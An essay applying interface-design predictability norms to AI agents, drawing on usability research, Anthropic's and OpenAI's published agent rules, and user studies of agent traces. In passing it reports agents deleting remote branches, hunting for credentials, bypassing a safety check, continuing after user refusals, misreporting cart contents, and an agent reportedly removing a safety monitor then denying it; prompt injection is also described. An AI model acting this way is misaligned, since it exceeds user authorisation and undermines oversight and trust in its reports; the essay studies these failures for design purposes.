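# Applying interface design norms of predictability to AI agents

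## What does predictability mean in interface design, and what changes with an agent?

In interface design, predictability is how well people can tell in advance what software will do. Designers have pursued it since at least the 1960s, mainly through four norms: software should not surprise its users, it should show them what they are working on, it should let them undo a step, and it should ask before it destroys anything. Designers developed these norms for programs that wait for a command, carry it out and stop.

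An *agent*, by contrast, is a product built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal the user states in ordinary language. Many of these actions have *side effects*, which are changes outside the conversation, such as a sent email, a deleted file or a payment.

Suppose someone with a neglected email account asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional mail older than six months. Doing this by hand might take an evening, and the person would see every message before deleting it. With an agent, the person writes one sentence and can then do something else. All four norms apply to that request, though not quite as their inventors intended.

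### What the norms were for

The *principle of least surprise* is that software should behave as its user expects. Programmers were already citing it in the late 1960s as the "law of least astonishment", often to criticize PL/I. In that IBM language, 25 + 1/3 could evaluate to 5.33 because the rules for numerical precision cut off the leading 2.

Cowlishaw (1984), in *The design of the REXX language*, turned the complaint into a design test. He was building a programming language at IBM for people who were not all professional programmers, and he asked whether each new feature had a high "astonishment factor", meaning that someone who accidentally misapplied it would find the result unpredictable. TRACE, a debugging command, failed this test. People could shorten its options to a single letter, so they often typed TRACE I. But the language originally let a variable stand in for almost any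 option, so if the program already used I as a loop counter, and the counter stood at 10, the computer read the command as TRACE 10. The computer was following the language's specification, but the result surprised the user, and Cowlishaw calls this "a correct but unexpected action". He changed the specification so that TRACE took the letter literally, even though this made the language more complex.

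*Direct manipulation* is an interface style in which the user acts on visible objects in small, reversible steps and sees each result at once. Dragging a file into a folder is a common example. Ben Shneiderman, who coined the term, wanted to spare people the work of translating a simple wish into command syntax and the anxiety of not knowing whether the command had worked. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, a paper from the 1990s, when he was arguing with Pattie Maes over software agents, he adds that users rarely need error messages because they can see when an action is taking them the wrong way and change direction.

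How well undo and confirmation deal with human error depends on the kind of error. The course notes for MIT's *User Interface Design & Implementation* separate slips (the person meant one action and performed another), lapses (the person forgot the goal, or their place in the procedure) and mistakes (the plan itself was wrong). Undo works very well for slips because people tend to notice them at once. A confirmation box before a destructive command also catches slips, but it is much less effective against mistakes, because someone with a wrong plan believes it is right and clicks Yes.

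Confirmation also slows the user down every time. The usability article *confirmation dialog* treats each box as an interruption that is worth the delay only when it prevents an error. Matuschak, in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*, would rather designers made every action undoable than added "Are you sure?" prompts to the dangerous ones. One of his examples is Gmail's option to undo a sent email. Gmail holds the message for several seconds, so it has not yet left when the user clicks undo. Working out what undo can restore after something has left is harder, and there is a separate theory about it.

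### Heuristics and gulfs

Most designers encounter these norms through Jakob Nielsen's usability heuristics, a list of ten broad rules for inspecting an interface. He wrote the first version with Rolf Molich in 1990 and revised it in *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics* (Nielsen, 1994). For the revision, he rated how well each of 101 rules from seven existing lists explained each of 249 usability problems from eleven earlier projects. He then looked for groups of rules that tended to explain the same problems.

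Undo was the core of one group, which he named "user control and freedom". Confirmation boxes fit best under "error prevention". No heuristic is devoted to least surprise, but "consistency and standards" covers much of it. A single consistency rule explained 23% of all the problems, more than any other rule. Direct manipulation falls under two groups, showing users what the system is doing and letting them recognise their options instead of remembering them. The other heuristics cover things like plain wording, shortcuts, clutter and help pages.

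Nielsen built a set of ten rules one at a time, choosing each for the problems that the earlier ones had left unexplained. Reversible actions added only 3 percentage points of coverage across all the problems, but 7 among the 82 serious ones, which could badly delay people or stop them finishing. This difference matters more for agents than it did in 1994.

The heuristics are less precise than their fame suggests. Nielsen did all the ratings himself, his seven main factors accounted for only 30% of the variance, and he left open whether the heuristics would be as useful for finding new problems as for explaining old ones. The eleven projects had text-based, graphical or telephone-operated interfaces, so the list summarizes the problems people had when they operated such systems themselves. The paper lists nine heuristics, and the familiar list adds a tenth, on help and documentation. Nielsen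 writes in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined* (2023) that the ten have not changed since 1994.

Donald Norman's two gulfs explain why such rules work. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes the *gulf of execution* as the gap between what a person wants and the commands a system accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether the goal has been met. In the paper's example, an operator wants to control how fast the water level in a tank is rising, but the gauge shows only the current level. The operator can work out the rate, but only by watching the gauge, remembering earlier readings and subtracting. A dial for the rate of change would close most of the gulf of evaluation.

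For the inbox request, an agent nearly eliminates the gulf of execution, because the user only has to know what they want and the agent supplies the plan. But evaluating the result gets harder. Like the gauge on the tank, a closing message such as "I deleted 3,140 promotional emails" is accurate but doesn't show whether the user wanted any of those emails. A user deleting them by hand would have found out along the way.

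### Three things a user may want to predict

"Predictable" can refer to the software's next action, to the final result, or to the limits of what the software will ever do. Software can easily be predictable in one of these senses and not in another. Shneiderman gives the example of a car's ignition. Turning the key sets off algorithms that vary with engine temperature and air pressure. Hardly any driver could name the steps, but every driver can predict that the engine will start. The difference is greater with a strong chess program. Its opponent cannot predict the next move, but can predict the result fairly well and be certain that the program will not rearrange the files on the computer.

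With direct manipulation the distinction hardly matters, since each step is so small that the next action *is* the result, and the menus mark the limits. In the inbox case there are three separate questions:

- Next action: will the agent click the unsubscribe link in a newsletter, or set up a filter that hides it?
- Final result: which messages will be left at the end, and which newsletters will still arrive?
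- Limits: could it ever empty the bin, reply to a sender, or type the user's phone number into a web form?

Of these, the next action is probably the least important to predict for most of the job. People delegate so they don't have to follow each step, and an agent whose every click they could foresee would save them little besides typing. Knowing the agent's limits matters most, because the limits hold even when the user is wrong about the result. Knowing the next action becomes valuable again just before an irreversible step.

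### How an agent turns a request into side effects

An agent consists of a model, some tools and a loop. The model is a large neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot read or change a mailbox by itself, so the surrounding program provides tools, which are operations such as searching the mail, opening a message, deleting it, loading a web page or clicking on a point on the screen. The loop starts when the program gives the model the user's request and a list of the tools. The model responds with the name of one tool and the details needed to run it. The program runs that tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and makes its next choice, and this repeats until the model writes a closing message or the program reaches a limit on steps.

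For the inbox, the agent might search for mail containing the word "unsubscribe", read the first fifty results, pick a sender whose messages the user has never opened, and follow the link at the bottom of the latest one. The link leads to a page with a form asking for an email address and a reason for leaving, which the agent then fills in. Nobody wrote this sequence beforehand, and the last step depends on what the page happened to contain.

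Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, studied products that use the ordinary screen interface, scrolling and pressing buttons, and that can change a user's files or place orders. They reviewed eleven such agents, interviewed eight practitioners, and had 20 people give tasks to a researcher posing as an agent. Their design considerations cover how users phrase requests, how the agent explains its activity, how much control users have, and what users expect of it. The last three are long-standing concerns in interface design. Because a human played the agent, the sessions are better evidence of what people want from an agent than of how real ones behave. Liang and colleagues also take from earlier research two reasons why AI products are hard to design for. Nobody is sure what the system can do or how it will fail, which makes its limits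 hard to predict, and the range of possible outputs is enormous, which makes its results hard to predict.

An agent also uses interfaces itself, so the old norms now apply to the applications it operates as well as to the agent. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed Nielsen's ten usability heuristics with agents as the users. They judged that five carry over directly, including consistency and error prevention, and that five need adapting, including visibility of system status and user control. Visibility needs adapting because these agents see separate screenshots, not a continuous picture. If a mail program shows an "Undo" button for five seconds after a deletion, a person can use it, but an agent whose next screenshot comes six seconds later never sees it. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt test interfaces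 with changes such as steadier layouts and explicit controls, agents' success rates rose by as much as 46 percentage points on the relevant tasks. Some seemingly unpredictable agent behavior may therefore come from applications whose state isn't visible in screenshots.

### Four assumptions that an agent breaks

The old norms assume that one command has one effect, as when pressing Delete removes the selected message. The inbox request may produce hundreds of deletions and dozens of visits to outside websites, in an order the agent decides as it works. People ran large batches of actions before agents existed, and Hutchins and colleagues thought a script, a written list of instructions for the computer, was usually the best way to handle repetitive work. A person can read a script before running it. An agent can also write out a plan in advance, but it may have to depart from that plan as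 soon as it reaches an unexpected web page.

They also assume that the same input gives the same output. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and types "dw" without any conscious step in between. Practice can build that sort of mastery only if "dw" does the same thing every time. An agent's model usually works with some randomness. Liu and colleagues ran their agents at a temperature of 1.0. At that setting, the program draws each next piece of text in proportion to the probabilities the model gives it, so two runs of the same request can diverge at any step. The inbox also changes between runs, and the vendor may replace the model. Older software had hidden variation too, as with TRACE I, but a puzzled REXX user could look up the value of I. An agent's user has no comparable place to look up why it counted a shop's receipt as promotional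 on Tuesday and not on Monday.

Undo depends on the effect staying inside the application. A word processor can restore a paragraph because it holds both the document and the history of changes to it. When an agent unsubscribes from a newsletter, the change happens in the sender's database, where the mail program can't reverse it. Sending email has always had effects outside the application, but a person used to press Send each time, and that irreversible step stood out from the reversible ones around it. When an agent deletes a message (which most mail services keep in a bin for a while) and then submits a form to a stranger's website, it makes two consecutive tool calls, and the irreversible one no longer stands out.

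The last assumption is that the user is watching. Visible results and Gmail's few seconds to undo a sent email help only someone who is still looking at the screen, and people delegate to an agent so that they don't have to look. A confirmation box can bring the user back, but by then they have lost track of the task, and each interruption uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. In 1999, Eric Horvitz treated that trade-off as a calculation, weighing the disruption of asking against the harm of acting wrongly. Shneiderman complained that the agent designs of the 1990s rarely let anyone monitor the agent's performance, and that their advocates usually avoided saying who was responsible when it failed.

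In the inbox, all four can fail at once. Suppose that early in the run the agent files an airline's booking confirmations under promotional mail because they come from the same address as the airline's offers. It then applies the same judgement to every message from the airline while the user is away. The user made no slip and had nothing to undo at the time. They find out when they need a receipt, perhaps after the bin has been emptied automatically.

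## Can an agent follow the principle of least surprise?

An agent can surprise its user by doing the same job differently each time, or by doing something the user never agreed to. For example, the inbox agent might deal with unread newsletters by clicking "unsubscribe" links on Monday and by setting up filters on Tuesday. Or, if a sender's web form won't submit without a phone number, the agent might type in the user's. This second kind of surprise is *overreach*, an action that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised.

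Language designers like Cowlishaw rarely had to distinguish variation from overreach, because a command with a fixed meaning neither varies nor takes the initiative. Whether an agent can follow the principle of least surprise depends on that distinction. Nobody can remove all variation from an agent's behavior, but users can live with most of it. Overreach matters more to them, though the evidence is partly indirect.

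### Why the same request gives different behavior

Besides random sampling, an agent's behavior depends on its context, its memory and the model version. The context is all the text the model reads during a run, and parts of it can drop out. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT shortens a conversation when it gets too long, favoring the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts the model can still see. Someone who told the agent an hour ago to leave the school's newsletters alone can't be certain that the instruction is still in the context.

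Memory carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI added guidance on it when it revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a pregnancy in one conversation and, in another, asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The message must not mention the pregnancy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the old and new versions, summarises the guidance as saying that the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information, and should use that knowledge silently or naturally where it can. Using it silently makes the reply smoother, but the user then cannot tell which memory changed the result.

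A new model, or a new set of rules for training it, can change behavior suddenly. In 2025 OpenAI justified its written defaults partly by arguing that a model that had to derive everything from broad principles would be harder to predict. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the 2026 revision drops most of the style rules. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. By OpenAI's earlier argument, tone and layout should become harder to predict, though few people will mind much.

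Variation between runs becomes serious when the agent oversteps in some runs but not others. An agent that gives out a phone number without permission in one run out of fifty is arguably worse than one that does so every time, because the user learns from the other forty-nine runs to stop checking. A team can measure how consistently an agent behaves across repeated runs, but an agent that always overstepped would get a perfect score.

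### Reasonable behavior as the standard

Shneiderman objected that AI makes interfaces less predictable, and so less usable. By the late 2000s, defenders of AI had a good reply, which was that complex software was already too complex to predict exactly, even without AI. Few people who insert a picture into a Microsoft Word document can say exactly where it will land. On this view, predictability and usability go together in simple interfaces, but for something as large as Windows it is better to ask whether the software behaves reasonably. A program that learns and has information about the user's work might even become easier to predict. But they said such a program should be able to explain what it did and why, and should fall back on ordinary menus and buttons when it can't determine what to do.

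An experiment from the same period gives the reply some support. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008), 23 volunteers used a modified version of Word with an extra toolbar, whose eight buttons changed as they worked. The screen showed a picture of a button, which the volunteer had to find and click, either in its usual menu or on the extra toolbar if it was there. Everyone did four sets of 60 clicks. In two sets the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most people worked out. In the other two its contents changed at random, to imitate an algorithm too complex to follow. Under each rule, the toolbar contained the right button 50% of the time in one set and 70% in the other.

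| | Random, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 50% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the set (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Used the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "Useful" (out of 7) | 3.36 | 4.77 | 3.73 | 4.77 |
| "Frustrating" (out of 7) | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| "In control" (out of 7) | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| "Knew when the toolbar would help" (out of 7) | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |

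Gajos and colleagues expected predictability to improve satisfaction and use of the toolbar more than accuracy would, but it mostly helped less. Better accuracy saved people about 20 seconds a set, while predictability saved no time. People finished sooner with the random but 70% accurate toolbar than with the predictable but 50% accurate one, and found the random one more useful and less frustrating. Predictability did help people feel in control, about as much as accuracy did. Gajos and colleagues therefore warn that a gain in one can't fully make up for a loss in the other. People also read intentions into the random toolbar, often assuming that it was trying to "guess" or "help".

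This is decent evidence that people will tolerate not knowing what software will do next if the results are good. But the toolbar's limits never changed. It could only rearrange its own eight buttons, it never clicked one, and every button stayed available in its old place. When it guessed wrong, the user had only wasted a glance. A toolbar can be wrong 30% of the time and still be convenient, but it would be a disaster if an agent were wrong about 30% of the messages it deleted, even if each guess had looked reasonable.

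As an analogy, the picture in Word has the same weakness. It may land in an odd place, but the user sees it at once and can move it. People judge whether behavior is reasonable after they have seen it, and that judgement protects them only if they see the behavior in time to object.

### Reasonable steps past the boundary

Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

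- Overeager behavior: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. It might use a password it happened to find.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how far an action will reach, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- Prompt injection: someone has planted instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows those instead of the user's.
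- Misalignment: the model pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment of this kind in practice. Still, it would be unwise to treat it as hypothetical. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent of its own had got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. That doesn't settle whether the agent was pursuing its own goal.

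Strictly speaking, an agent overreaches only when it is overeager, like the one that gave out the phone number, which needed a firmer limit. Deleting the airline confirmations in the inbox example was an honest mistake, because the user had asked the agent to delete promotional mail and it misjudged what counted. The user is just as unhappy with the result, but this agent needed better information.

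The causes overlap more than the list suggests. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a software project, and programmers keep some on their own computers and others on a server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, used a search pattern to select some, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic objects that the request was vague, that the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and that the user may have meant only the local branches. The company calls this a misinterpreted instruction and also counts it as overeager, and both descriptions fit.

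The problem was largely due to the wording of the request. "Clean up" describes how things should look afterwards but doesn't specify what may be removed. OpenAI uses the same phrase in an example of a misunderstood task, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files.

Anthropic's remedy is to ask whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. Anything risky that the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is only a question. The other incidents fail the test in the same way:

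- A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.
- After a login error, an agent searched through configuration files for other credentials.
- When a safety check blocked the release of some software, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.
- An agent that wanted to share a script for debugging prepared to post it to an outside website, although the user might have considered it confidential.

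Each of these steps brought the agent closer to what the user wanted. Anthropic says that overeager actions look like reasonable problem-solving, which is a serious problem for using reasonableness as the standard. Anthropic's classifier for blocking these actions still let through 17% of 52 real cases, mostly because it detected the danger but misclassified something in the session as consent. A standard for agents has to include what the user has authorised as well as what makes sense.

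Applying Anthropic's test to every step would leave an agent almost nothing to decide. The company exempts harmless operations, such as reading files, and edits inside the project, which the user can review later.

### Inside the permissions, outside the task

Permissions can limit an agent, but they are less specific than tasks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project. Neither agent necessarily broke a permission, but both used their permissions to do more than the person expected.

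A third interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask first. After several refusals, it stopped asking and continued by another route. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent that continues after a refusal may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had. Part of the problem is that a "deny" button doesn't distinguish between "don't open my passwords file" and "don't attempt anything that needs my password".

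Many people in the survey judge a permission request by whether it fits the task. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 63.6% said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected, and 67.3% said they are less likely to grant one that doesn't match the task. A well-defined scope makes 81.3% more willing to grant access. However, 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which would rule out the inbox job for them.

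In the full sample, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% had doubts about the actions agents claimed to be taking. Perhaps respondents understand the tool in general but doubt particular reports. Salerno and colleagues point out that people tend to overrate their understanding.

This evidence doesn't prove that overreach bothers people more than variation does. The interviewers asked specifically about unexpected behavior related to permissions, so they were likely to hear stories of overreach. After a trial run, they dropped a survey question on unexpected behavior because the answer options felt too restrictive, so the study can't show how common overreach is. The participants were volunteers who described their own habits, and all worked in software.

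The better argument is that some surprises do more harm than others. If the agent tidies an inbox in an unexpected way but produces the same result, the user loses nothing and may never notice. If it sends someone a phone number, the user can't take it back. Gajos and colleagues' volunteers tolerated randomness when it was similarly harmless, but nobody has shown that people would tolerate it when the results can't be undone.

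### OpenAI's rule against "bad surprises"

OpenAI tried to write a version of the principle for agents in its October 2025 Model Spec. It told its models to minimise the chance of "bad surprises", which it defined as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" of actions the user might not have meant to allow. This target is much narrower than Cowlishaw's. It excludes a new route to the same result, because the outcome isn't negative, and a misplaced picture, because the harm isn't durable. Even TRACE 10 would hardly count, since it presumably did no lasting damage.

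To keep such surprises rare, OpenAI required a *scope of autonomy*, the agreed limits within which an agent may act without asking. The scope covers the smaller goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts (money, time, access to data) and when the agent must stop and ask. Sometimes the product sets the scope. For example, if a programmer has turned on automatic code changes, an agent asked to fix a memory leak may edit the code directly. For a complicated task, the agent and the user negotiate the scope, much as a consulting firm submits a description of the work before starting.

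In OpenAI's example, a user wants a trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the model to book everything through a saved travel account. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the model repeats the plan and adds two limits the user never mentioned, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It also states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights and asks for corrections before booking anything.

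OpenAI wanted these agreements in a form that software could check, and suggested a record called ScopeOfAutonomy with five fields. It gave no completed record, but one for the London trip might look like this, next to one for the inbox:

| Field | London trip | Inbox |
|---|---|---|
| allowed_tools | the saved travel account | mail search, archive, web browser |
| latest_time | 24 hours from approval | tonight |
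| max_cost | $4,000 | nothing |
| tool_constraints | flights from San Francisco only | no sending mail, no emptying the bin |
| additional_details | hotel near Canary Wharf, three nights, non-stop if possible | newsletters I don't read, promotional mail older than six months |

A program can check a fare against max_cost, or the clock against latest_time, without relying on the model's judgement, but it can't check additional_details this way because that field is free text. This is tolerable for the trip, since the worst outcomes are expensive ones and the budget caps them. For the inbox, nearly all the risk comes from how the model interprets "promotional", and no other field reduces that risk.

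OpenAI required an agent to stay within its scope, even when a step outside seemed to be in the user's best interest, and to ask if it needed a wider one. Every scope needed a shutdown timer. When it ran out, the agent had to stop until the user confirmed a new scope. Any other agents it brought in had to work under the same scope. OpenAI also wanted scopes wide enough to spare users repeated trivial confirmations, which might train them to say yes to everything.

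All this assumes that the user understands the scope they approve. Someone who agrees to $4,000 for a trip probably has a fair idea of what that means, but someone who agrees to "promotional mail" probably hasn't thought about airlines. Even so, an explicit agreement gives both the user and the software something to check the agent against. OpenAI has since brought part of the idea to consumers with Dots, its always-on agents. Users give a dot goals and define what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

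The 2025 rules told the model that even when it stayed in scope, it should keep side effects, especially irreversible ones, small and in proportion to the task. OpenAI counted more things as side effects than most users would. Besides obvious cases such as buying a ticket or deleting a file, it included loading a web page whose address contained the user's private data. Before an irreversible step, the model was supposed to consider making a backup, trying a dry run, or writing down what it had done and how to reverse it.

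One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the inbox request, but the mail to delete is "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional mail instead of deleting it. In the reply OpenAI condemns, the assistant starts deleting immediately. It doesn't ask in either reply what the user meant by old emails from the last six months. Read literally, the request covers only recent mail, but the user may want to delete the older mail instead. Archiving is preferable because it would make that mistake recoverable, but the user would still be surprised.

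### What the October 2026 version changes

The new version relies more on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must handle situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. This is close to the older reply to Shneiderman, and it carries the same risk that a model will overreach in ways that look reasonable.

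In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may suggest that they could regret it, but it must not treat its own forecast of their regret as a decision they have made. OpenAI also added a rule against using delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction, which is what the Codex user suspected had happened. OpenAI conceded in both versions of the document that its models do not fully reflect it, so they may not yet follow any of this.

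The change most relevant to surprise came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI made the Model Spec rule "Control and communicate side effects" a user-level principle. In October 2025, that rule and the rule on scope were both root-level, so neither users nor developers could override them. A user-level rule is a default that applies until a user, or the developer who built the application, explicitly sets it aside. A guideline is weaker, and a hint from the context is enough to override it.

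Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, but reports an assessment by Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. That is mostly right. Under the old version, a user could already authorise almost any ordinary side effect by widening the scope, for instance by insisting that the agent delete promotional mail rather than archive it. But the user couldn't waive the duty of care itself. On a plain reading of the new level, they now can, by telling the agent to clear the mailbox as fast as possible and skip the backups and warnings. They have to say so explicitly, because an impatient tone might override a guideline but wouldn't override a user-level rule.

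Some of the old protection remains. A root-level rule still requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm is one of the new version's five values and includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

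A developer's override is more worrying than a user's, because users know when they have waived a protection themselves but may never see the instructions a developer gives the model. For example, a company selling an inbox agent could tell it to delete mail without first listing the messages, and its customers would lose that safeguard without having agreed to give it up.

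## What remains of direct manipulation when the agent does the work?

With direct manipulation, people catch their mistakes because they see each step and can change the next one. An agent takes those steps itself, so its makers instead offer a record of what it did, a plan to edit beforehand, and buttons to pause, stop or take control. Stopping the agent can prevent further steps but doesn't undo finished ones. So far, studies suggest that the record helps people find errors less than designers hoped, but that editing the plan and the results makes people feel more in control.

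### Three properties and a debate

Shneiderman defined direct manipulation by three properties:

1. The objects and actions that matter to the user stay visible.
2. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons instead of writing commands in a complex syntax.
3. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect on the object shows immediately.

He used "immediately" to mean within a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder program plotted 1,500 films as colored marks, by year and popularity. The display changed as users dragged a slider for length or clicked on a category. Titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained.

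He showed it in 1997, when he twice debated Pattie Maes, who built software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Another of his displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Some odd yellow lines looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed a group of people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a viewer might notice.

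Maes thought direct manipulation suited an older kind of computer, on which files stayed where their owner put them and nothing changed unless the owner changed it. The web changed constantly and was too large to show on a screen. Computers were also reaching people with less training, who had more and more to keep track of. She argued that people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point. Her agents learned a user's interests, acted without being asked and kept running while the user did something else. One from her laboratory, Letizia, tracked which web pages a person read and looked ahead for others of interest.

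In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Shneiderman doubted that software could easily work out what users intended, or that a vague statement of a goal would usually be enough. He argued that people who chose visible actions themselves would stay in control and could then accept responsibility for the result. Maes expected people to stop "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes" and to work with agents cooperatively. Both mentioned video recorders that their owners couldn't program, but Maes concluded that people needed agents to help them, while Shneiderman concluded that people avoid systems they can't predict.

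Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the debate format suggests. Maes's agents worked out of sight and showed only their results. In a 2005 summary of the debate for an MIT course, a student named Knouf pointed out that users would then need a direct manipulation interface to those results. Shneiderman wanted computers to take over repetitive work, as long as users specified it by acting on visible objects and could halt it, resume it and undo its effects. Both accepted that software would carry out many steps unwatched, but they differed over who should specify those steps.

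Maes was right about vague goals, since current agents turn a one-sentence request into a long series of mostly sensible steps. Her view of responsibility is harder to accept when an agent may delete someone's mail.

### What a trace shows

A *trace* is the record of an agent's steps that the user sees. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft that shows the trace as text on one side of the screen and the agent's live web browser on the other. Each step of the plan has its own banner, which folds up when the step is finished. The trace keeps screenshots, a progress bar counts completed steps, and a red dot marks any task that is waiting for the user. A written answer appears at the end.

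The taxonomy by Liang and colleagues lists 21 design considerations, six of which concern explaining what the agent is doing. These six include whether the agent previews its next action, how it reports its status to a user who has moved on to another task, and whether the history stays available afterwards. The taxonomy can serve as a checklist, but Liang and colleagues did not test which options work best.

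Even a complete trace is a poor substitute for Shneiderman's first property, which is keeping the objects in view, because a trace mostly shows actions. In one test of Magentic-UI, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. For the inbox, a view of the bin grouped by sender would be more useful than three thousand lines reading "moved message to bin".

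The source of each line matters too. The program that runs the agent's tools can record which ones it ran, but the model writes the explanations and the closing summary, which can be wrong. The sentence "I deleted 3,140 promotional emails" is safer to trust if the number comes from the mailbox rather than the model.

### Do traces help people find errors?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The first seems to be the same study that Mozannar and colleagues report in another paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

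In that study, people used Magentic-UI, with its ordinary trace, for three tasks at once. They added a pizza to a cart, collected a website's tuna appetizer recipes in a file, and worked out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's own website and said this defeated the point, but trusted the agent anyway.

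Many participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways of summarising it. Participants reviewed a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was right.

| Summary of the trace | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 391 |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 63% | 390 |
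| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 |

The numbers are only suggestive, because each design had its own three tasks and some tasks may have been harder. Participants' written explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which showed the process most clearly, did worst. Earlier defenders of AI interfaces had proposed judging software by whether it behaves reasonably, but in this study that test led people to approve mistakes.

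For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each answer.

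Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new interface and 35 (73%) with the ordinary trace. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra successes were correct answers that people using the ordinary trace had rejected. When people missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

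With only twelve participants, these results are uncertain. Those who found an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The interval for the difference in false confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have reduced the differences between the interfaces.

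The check marks may be part of the problem. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, but based them on the agent's own account, so when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the user saw a green check mark. An interface that checked requirements independently might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

Showing evidence doesn't always make people more confident. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI significantly less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Participants' feelings changed in the opposite direction in the Microsoft study, but neither study found a clear corresponding change in performance or behavior.

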